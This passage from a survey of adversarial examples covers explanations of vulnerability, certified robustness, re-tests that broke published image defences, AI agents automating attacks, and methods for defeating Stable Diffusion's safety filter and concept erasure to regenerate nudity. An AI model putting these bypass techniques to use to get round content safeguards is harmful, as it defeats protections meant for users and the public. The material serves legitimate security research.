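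4. They relabelled the picture with the target class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on clean photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of the clean photographs right with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. Guessing would score 10%, and a classifier trained on the original data scored 95.3%. The fixed-rule result is more striking because learning from visible shapes would produce wrong answers. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learns from those shapes will call a clean dog a cat. The new classifier could only have learned the right answers from patterns in the tiny alterations.

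So those alterations must contain patterns that really do go with the target class in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant classifier relied on. A classifier given ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures resisted attacks reasonably well, which suggests that the vulnerability is partly a property of the data.

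Their account also explains why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar faint patterns, so a change that exploits one network's patterns should work on the other. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those pictures.

There are good reasons to doubt that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other models and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't manipulate non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and proposes using a group of models to distinguish them from attacks that do. It also finds that non-robust features remain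 in datasets that researchers had believed to be free of them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute the description of non-robust features as "useful". They tested these features in other kinds of training, such as teaching a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture, and found them of little use, while robust features carried over well. They see non-robust features as shortcuts that suit one style of training. They also found that networks trained on robust features alone, without labels, were still mostly easy to attack, so removing non-robust features from the data may not be enough to prevent attacks.

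### Too many features for the space

None of this says how a network stores its features, which is where superposition comes in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 500 units has room for at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents 2,000 features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature will also pick up a little of the others. With $a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ for its direction (of length one), the reading for feature $j$ is

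$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is the interference. It is usually small because most features are absent from any one picture. But if 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the reading for "dog" rises by 0.5, even though the attacker never changed the "dog" feature directly.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea on a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The network packs in more features when each one is rarer, so Gorton and Lewis could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 such networks and attacked each with changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability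 dipped where the features had settled into opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis also studied a real network, the image classifier ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different sizes. Because the features in such a network can't be counted directly, they trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Images altered by PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as clean images did.

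The evidence from ResNet18 is much weaker than the evidence from toy models. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason for the lower reconstruction error, but this error is only an indirect measure of superposition. They also couldn't change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, so they couldn't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so a program can recompute the right answer after every attack. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.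 When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their directions almost exactly matched those predicted from the overlaps between classes. Whether an attack on one network also worked on another depended on how similarly the two had arranged their classes. The transfer rate rose from 5% when the input values were unrelated to 98% when strong correlations forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

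They then narrowed the last layer of a real image classifier. On CIFAR-10, with two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on the other classes. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, though attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional classifier was also much less accurate on clean pictures, at 58.7% against 89.3% for the wider version. At least in the last layer, interference explains the most when a network has unusually few dimensions for its number of classes.

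In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account to non-robust features. Elimadi used the same toy network, made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 faint, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested, which left fewer features to pack in. However, the setup nearly guaranteed this result, because the attacks were several times larger than any faint feature could be, so those features were of little use to a network trained against them. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy features only approximate what Ilyas and colleagues meant by non-robust features.

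### Where the explanations agree and differ

Several of these accounts are compatible. The linear account explains why many small changes add up, and superposition offers a reason why a network is sensitive in some directions rather than others. Gorton and Lewis's account is also consistent with the results of the relabelling experiment. On their reading, the new classifier learned something from the alterations because they were made of real features that happened to interfere with the target.

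The accounts imply different fixes. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a faint pattern is fragile however the network stores it, and the fix is to stop the network from using it. Stevinson and colleagues think the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label. If so, giving a network more room to store features, while keeping its training pictures the same, should make it harder to fool. The artificial task that Stevinson and colleagues used can't show which account is right, because all of its input values are real evidence and it has no non-robust features.

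Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, this set extended in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 20. A set that extends in nearly every dimension lies close to every picture, so a small change to a picture is enough to move it into the set. They predicted that networks whose sets had fewer dimensions would be more robust, and found this across 18 networks. They sampled each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. This is itself a kind of attack, so the correlation may partly come from measuring the same weakness twice.

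No single account covers all the evidence. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem applies to random networks, which have learned no features from data. Nakkiran's examples work without non-robust features, and the wider classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues remained vulnerable even when little interference remained. The most direct test would be to change one suspected cause inside a full-sized classifier, hold the rest fixed, and measure robustness, but nobody yet has a good way to do this for superposition.

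### A guarantee that needs no explanation

A defender can prove that a classifier resists small changes without knowing why ordinary classifiers don't. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by adding noise. Their method takes any classifier $C$, runs it on many copies of a picture with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common label has probability at least $p_A$, and every other label has probability at most $p_B$, then no change with an $\ell_2$ length below

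$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution: it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

For example, let $\sigma$ be 0.5, which is half the brightness range and looks like heavy grain. If the classifier returns "panda" for 90% of the noisy copies, then $p_A = 0.9$, $p_B$ is at most 0.1, and $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

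The proof bounds how far a change to the picture can lower the share of "panda" answers. The change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share can fall only gradually. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible $C$ is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the change. For that classifier, a change of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Because $C$ could be such a classifier, no one can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

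In practice the program has to estimate the probabilities from noisy copies of the picture. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. The table gives the share of ImageNet test pictures that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee out to each radius.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct without attack | Guaranteed $\ell_2$ radius | Correct with guarantee |
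|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, since the classifier has to work from noisier images. The radii are also small. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each one by less than half a step out of 255. An attack that changes every value by the common limit of 8/255 has length 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the table.

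Newer methods mostly aim to reduce the computation needed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports computing guarantees nearly ten times faster, with higher certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random sampling altogether by limiting how fast the network's output can change, and applies this to models with billions of parameters. Its guarantees avoid the 0.1% chance of being false that comes with sampling, which matters if an attacker can search for inputs whose guarantees are false.

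## Studies that re-tested defences of image classifiers

Guarantees like those of Cohen and colleagues cover only small changes, so most designers of defences have relied on experiments. They attack their own classifier and report how many pictures it still labels correctly. Because a weak attack can also produce a high score, other researchers attack the published defence with full knowledge of how it works and compare the remaining accuracy with the designers' figure. They use the same dataset and perturbation budget so that any difference comes from the attack.

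Researchers call an attack adaptive when it is designed with knowledge of the defence. A person studies the defence and decides what the attack should optimise, and an algorithm such as PGD then searches for the altered picture. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple algorithms of this kind break image defences far more effectively than any human could, whereas attacks on ordinary computer systems depend mostly on human ingenuity. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues call the adaptive test the most important part of any paper on a defence. They consider tests against attackers who ignore the defence to be of very limited use.

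*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which designers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. Early in this cycle, in 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left attackers without a useful gradient to follow. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

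Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Raising a value from 114 to 115 then changes nothing, because both round to 112. The gradient is therefore zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the pixels. But raising the value from 114 to 122 changes the rounded value to 128, and a well-chosen set of such changes can still fool the classifier. The defence makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors had stalled for a similar reason.

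Athalye and colleagues found three causes of the problem:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step, such as rounding, whose gradient is missing or wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the picture or the network at random, so the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a network many times in a row, and the gradient is a product with one factor for each run. If every factor is 0.5, the product after 50 runs is below $10^{-15}$.

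For shattered gradients, they used a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let $h$ be the troublesome step and $f$ the classifier that follows it. Many such steps are meant to clean up a picture without changing it much, so $h(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the real $h$ to get the classifier's answer, but computes the gradient as if $h$ did nothing:

$$\nabla_x L(f(h(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = h(x)}$$

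Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. Against defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, the same method used to make the 3D-printed turtle fool a classifier from many viewpoints. When the gradient vanishes, the attacker can use BPDA or search only among pictures that $h$ would leave unchanged.

The table shows one defence of each type, at a budget of 8/255. The first rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The second resizes the picture at random and pads its edges. The third uses a generative model to make the picture more typical.

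| Defence | Cause | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered gradients | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic gradients | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

The attack that partly succeeded was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with a similar one from a generator. The defended classifier kept 55% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues argue that this was due to flaws in the replacement step, because a perfect version would have let adversarial examples through.

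Random resizing's designers had considered an attack over many more random draws but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over the draws made the attack practical.

Some of the original results already contained warnings. When the designers of thermometer encoding combined it with training on attacked pictures, their white-box attack left 80% accuracy and their black-box attack left 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been failing for some other reason. Athalye and colleagues list this and four other signs of a hidden gradient:

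- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures, although it could turn every picture into the same grey square.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

A defence can pass these checks and still appear more robust than it is. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler fault, in which the gradient exists but one part of the loss dominates it and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

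### Thirteen defences that followed the advice

By 2020 most designers tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, ten of which came with some adaptive test, and reduced the robustness of all thirteen below the claimed level. For twelve of the defences, the designers replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

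One of the thirteen, Ensemble Diversity, trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, so that a change that fools one network should be less likely to fool the others. The designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps out of 255.

Nothing in this design should hide gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected ordinary attacks to work. Two odd results in the original paper suggested to them that its attacks had stopped too early. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than one of the best classifiers trained on attacked pictures (30.4% against 27.8%), which seemed unlikely. PGD also did worse than an attack that differed only in its starting point.

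The designers had run PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. With these settings, an attack that starts from the original picture reaches the edge of the budget only if it never changes direction. Tramèr and colleagues took the designers' code and networks and strengthened the attack one change at a time.

| Attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| The designers' version | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
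| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each picture | 7% |
| A second attack on the pictures that survived | 5% |
| Several runs of the second attack | 0% |

The second attack works in the opposite direction to PGD. It starts with a heavily altered picture that the classifier already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. The defence's designers had tried many attacks, but several were similar to PGD and so failed when it did.

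In other cases the attack had the wrong objective. A detector called The Odds are Odd adds random noise to a picture and rejects it if the classifier's scores shift in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It catches standard attacks easily because they produce pictures that are either abnormally close to a class boundary or classified with abnormal confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. After they also accounted for the random noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of the altered pictures.

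Another defence, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, gives each class its own detector, and an attacker has to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier returns. The researchers who re-tested it thought its designers had done almost everything right in their own tests. However, the designers' attack raised the scores of several detectors at once, which used some of the permitted change to the image on detectors it didn't need to fool. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

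Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result does not show that every defence of the period would have failed. They do report every defence they chose. One of them protects speech recognition rather than image classification. Some kept part of their robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues say the underlying ideas may still have merit. The re-tests do show that surviving the designer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust, even when the designer is competent and honest. Tramèr and colleagues beat these defences by making better use of known techniques, without needing new ones.

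### Why adversarial training survived

Two of the nine defences came through the 2018 re-test with their claims intact. Both were forms of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues' version looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

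For each batch of training pictures, the program solves the attacker's inner problem by running PGD on each picture against the current network, then the trainer's outer problem by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It repeats this with the next batch and the new weights. If PGD takes ten steps, every training step needs about ten extra gradient calculations.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network kept 47% accuracy, a modest result, since the attack still succeeded on more than half of the pictures. But adversarial training contains no step that blocks the gradient, and the original tests showed none of the warning signs, so nothing suggested that the attack was failing for a technical reason. The other defence that held up, cascade adversarial training, also trains on attacked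 pictures made with an earlier network. Its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half that perturbation size.

Adversarial training depends on a strong attack, because a network trained against a weak one can learn to resist only that attack. Thermometer encoding, trained against an attack suited to its ones and zeros, appeared to reach 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. Another of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump when the picture changes slightly. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 50% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope of the loss from 20,000 random changes around each point, accuracy fell to 0.16%, which meant that adding the defence had removed nearly all the robustness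 that adversarial training normally provides.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 models. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy on randomly altered pictures as well as on attacked ones, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures and widened the gap between performance on training pictures and on new ones.

Its protection also carries over poorly to other threat models. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on pictures covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. This made the classifiers more robust to patterns in other shapes but not in other colours.

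### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because many designers had chosen poor settings for their attacks, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help, so it works even when the gradient is useless. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

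RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Using the same test for every classifier makes the results comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saved computing time by using only three of AutoAttack's component attacks on a quarter of the test pictures. This shorter test gave accuracy figures about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

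AutoAttack is a fixed test, so it does not adapt to the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues compared it with their own attacks on four of the thirteen defences. On two of the four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while their own attacks had broken the defence completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious pictures. They add that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust.

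*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that add "dummy" classes to the classifier, where attacked pictures tend to end up. AutoAttack stops once a picture gets any label other than the true one, and a dummy class is the easiest to reach. A dummy label does the defender no harm, so the robustness score is inflated because AutoAttack stops without testing for changes that would cause real damage.

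### How robust the best classifiers are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for all 186 models on the four RobustBench leaderboards and compared these models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each leaderboard. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Pictures and budget | Models | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
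|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

These numbers come from Bunzel's tables and analysis of each leaderboard. Some of the figure captions give different numbers, including one that lists the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%.

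On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255 has risen from 47% in the 2018 re-test to 75.28%. AutoAttack still fools the best model on about one in five of the pictures that the model labels correctly without an attack. ImageNet attacks may change each pixel by only half as much, so ImageNet results would be further below those for CIFAR-10 if both used the same limit.

The robust models are also less accurate on images that have not been attacked. The top CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, and the top ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. For 90 of the models, Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary classifier with the same design. These robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5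 on ImageNet. The averages cover models of all ages, and the newest on RobustBench dates from 2024.

Larger networks and more training data have made classifiers more robust, but they may not close the gap. Zimmerli and colleagues describe an earlier study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with scale and levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer showed their original subject clearly and fooled people too.

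All four top-ranked models use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features. Flattening can hide gradients, so it is important to test the method with an adaptive attack. The designers built an attack that avoids disturbing the flattened features and ran it on ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the top-ranked ones. The attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but the network was still clearly more accurate under attack with MeanSparse than without it. The thirteen-defence study is a reason for other researchers to repeat the test on the full-sized models.

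### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. A language model agent that can read code and run experiments might do this analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such agents break published image defences.

AutoAdvExBench narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, often because it needed outdated software, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which use the same kinds of ideas but have short, clean code. An AI agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defence if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered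 images.

In the final version of the paper, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercise defences but only 37% of the real ones. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet broke 13%.

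In an earlier version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the form an attack needs, and obtained a gradient for 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its many-step attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself, while the agent was struggling with the code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

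The 37% score may understate or overstate the models' ability. Some of the defences may be robust enough that no attack could halve their accuracy, so even a perfect agent might score well below 100%. However, other researchers had already published attacks on several of the defences, and the models may have seen these in training, though giving an agent the attack paper did not help it much. Carlini and colleagues also simplified some defences, so a successful attack does not show that the original version fails.

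The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

### What a failed attack leaves unproved

The re-tests led to rules for evaluating a defence. Its designers should publish their code and state a claim that others can test, such as 90% accuracy against white-box attackers at a perturbation size of 8/255. They should finish the defence before designing the adaptive attack, and design a new attack if they later change the defence. The attack should start from several points and run until more steps no longer help. A higher value of its objective should always mean a more successful attack. Slowing an attack from one second to ten does not show that a defence is robust, because a real attacker can wait.

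When testers use several attacks, they should count a picture as correct only if it survives all of them. With $A$ for the set of attacks and $N$ for the number of pictures, this gives an upper limit on robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[C(a(x)) = y\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 40% of the pictures. The limit is 60% if they fool it on the same pictures and 20% if they fool it on entirely different ones. Adding an attack can lower the limit but never raise it.

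The published figure of 75.28% is a limit of this kind. Failed attacks cannot prove it correct, because a new attack could still show that it is too high. A defender may still have good reasons to think that a limit is close to the true accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues thought this about the defence whose accuracy they had reduced to 37%, because its design was simple and doubling the attack steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They accepted that this was a judgement and that they had not proved it.

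Scores computed without running an attack can have the same weakness. CLEVER uses gradients to estimate the smallest change that would fool a classifier. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that the estimate can be too high when the gradients are useless, so it is not a true lower limit. Certified defences such as randomized smoothing do provide a lower limit. If a certificate covers 40% of the test pictures at a given perturbation size and the best attack leaves 60% correctly classified, the classifier's robust accuracy at that size is between 40% and 60%.

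## Laboratory attacks on diffusion models through the prompt

Stable Diffusion became public in August 2022 with a safety filter that replaces unsafe pictures with a black image. The filter's code was open, but nobody had documented what it looked for. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked this out from the code.

The filter uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into a vector $I$ and compares it with 17 stored vectors $C_i$, each of which represents a forbidden subject. It blocks the picture if

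$$\cos(I, C_i) > T_i \quad \text{for at least one } i$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each subject has its own threshold $T_i$. The filter also stores three "special care" vectors. If a picture comes close to one of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds and so blocks more.

The developers had published the vectors but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases by running long lists of words through CLIP and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special ones described children. The filter had no entry for violence, so users could get gory pictures, including violent pictures of children, simply by asking for them, without any adversarial search.

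The filter was unreliable on nudity too. Unrelated details in a picture move its embedding away from the stored vectors, and one prompt that added such details got explicit pictures through about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless picture of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden instead. The developers said they hid the phrases to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues thought the secrecy did more harm than good, because it kept people building products on Stable Diffusion from noticing the gaps and adding their own checks.

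### Safe guidance and concept erasure

Because users can delete this filter from their own copies, researchers tried to build protection into the generation itself. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, did this without retraining the model. At each step the network makes a third noise prediction, $\varepsilon_S$, for a text that lists unwanted subjects such as violence and nudity. The program then steers away from it:

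$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + w(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_{\varnothing} - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Without $\gamma$ this is the ordinary guidance formula. The factor $\mu$ sets the strength separately for each value in the latent. It is zero wherever $\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_S$ reaches a threshold, which is intended to leave harmless parts of the picture alone. Of the method's four settings, the weakest starts after 15 steps, while the strongest, SLD-Max, starts immediately and can change the whole picture.

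To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They collected the prompts by searching a public gallery for 26 terms related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only 1.5% of the prompts scored as toxic on an automatic measure, so a filter for offensive words would miss most of them. Unprotected Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time. Safe guidance reduced this to 29% at its weakest setting and 9% at its strongest. Many of the remaining 9% were probably false alarms, since one of the two classifiers used to judge the pictures flags harmless ones at about that rate. A simpler method, the negative prompt, replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the unwanted subjects, and it reduced the rate to 18%.

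Concept erasure changes the weights instead. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a common target in later attacks, trains a copy of the network with new weights $\theta'$ so that its prediction for a concept $c$ becomes

$$\varepsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c) \;\leftarrow\; \varepsilon_\theta(z_t) - \eta\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the push that the words "Van Gogh", for example, give to the original network with weights $\theta$. The new network pushes the opposite way, with strength $\eta$. Another method, Forget-Me-Not, reduces the network's attention to the concept's words. Selective Amnesia trains the network to produce substitute pictures, such as clowns in place of a named celebrity. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) quotes ESD's designers as calling their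 method "not easy to circumvent" because it modifies the weights.

### From pixels to prompts

Attacks on these protections draw heavily on gradient attacks on classifiers, but a prompt is harder to adjust than a picture. It consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can raise a pixel value from 120 to 121 but can't change the token "cat" by a similarly small amount. Some attacks adjust a token's embedding freely and then replace it with the nearest real token, a step that corresponds to the projection in PGD. Others use the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then test them.

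The generator runs its network dozens of times for each picture, and computing a gradient through all those steps takes a lot of memory. Most of the attacks avoid this by using only the noise prediction at one randomly chosen step, as training does.

The attacker also has no correct label to move away from, so something else must represent the forbidden content. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks on erasure as searches for an input that makes the protected model's output as close as possible to a picture of the erased concept. The attacks differ mainly in how they measure that closeness and how much access they need.

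### Prompting4Debugging: copying an unprotected model

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, used an unprotected copy of Stable Diffusion to show the protected one what to do.

1. The unprotected model makes a forbidden picture from a prompt $q$.
2. The program turns the picture into a latent and adds noise to it, which gives $z_t$ for a random step $t$.
3. Both networks predict the noise in $z_t$. The unprotected one gets $q$ and the protected one gets a new prompt $q^*$.
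4. The program adjusts $q^*$ to bring the two predictions closer together, then repeats the comparison.

The objective is

$$\min_{q^*}\; \left\|\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, q) - \varepsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, q^*)\right\|_2^2$$

If the predictions agree at every step, the two models should make similar pictures. The program stores a continuous embedding for each token of $q^*$. In each of 3,000 iterations, it rounds these embeddings to real tokens to compute the loss, then applies the gradient to the continuous versions. One version of the attack writes 16 tokens from scratch, while the other keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every three original tokens.

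The attack requires the weights of both the unprotected and the protected model. Chin and colleagues tested it on prompts that produced nudity only in the unprotected model, and counted an attack as successful if any of three pictures contained nudity. At least one of the attack's two versions succeeded on 67% of prompts against ESD, 53% against SLD-Max and 41% against the negative prompt.

Some of this success comes from merely disturbing the prompt. Inserting random tokens worked on 14% of prompts against ESD and 18% against the negative prompt. Optimised insertions worked on 47% against ESD but only 20% against the negative prompt, barely more than random tokens did.

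Safe guidance also interfered with the search for prompts. When Chin and colleagues switched it off during the search and back on for the test, the 16-token version's success rate against SLD-Max rose from 26% to 41%. They compare this interference to the obfuscated gradients of some classifier defences.

### UnlearnDiffAtk: turning the training loss on the prompt

The unprotected model is unnecessary if the attacker has a picture of the forbidden subject. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, add noise $\varepsilon$ to such a picture and look for the prompt that best helps the protected model to predict that noise:

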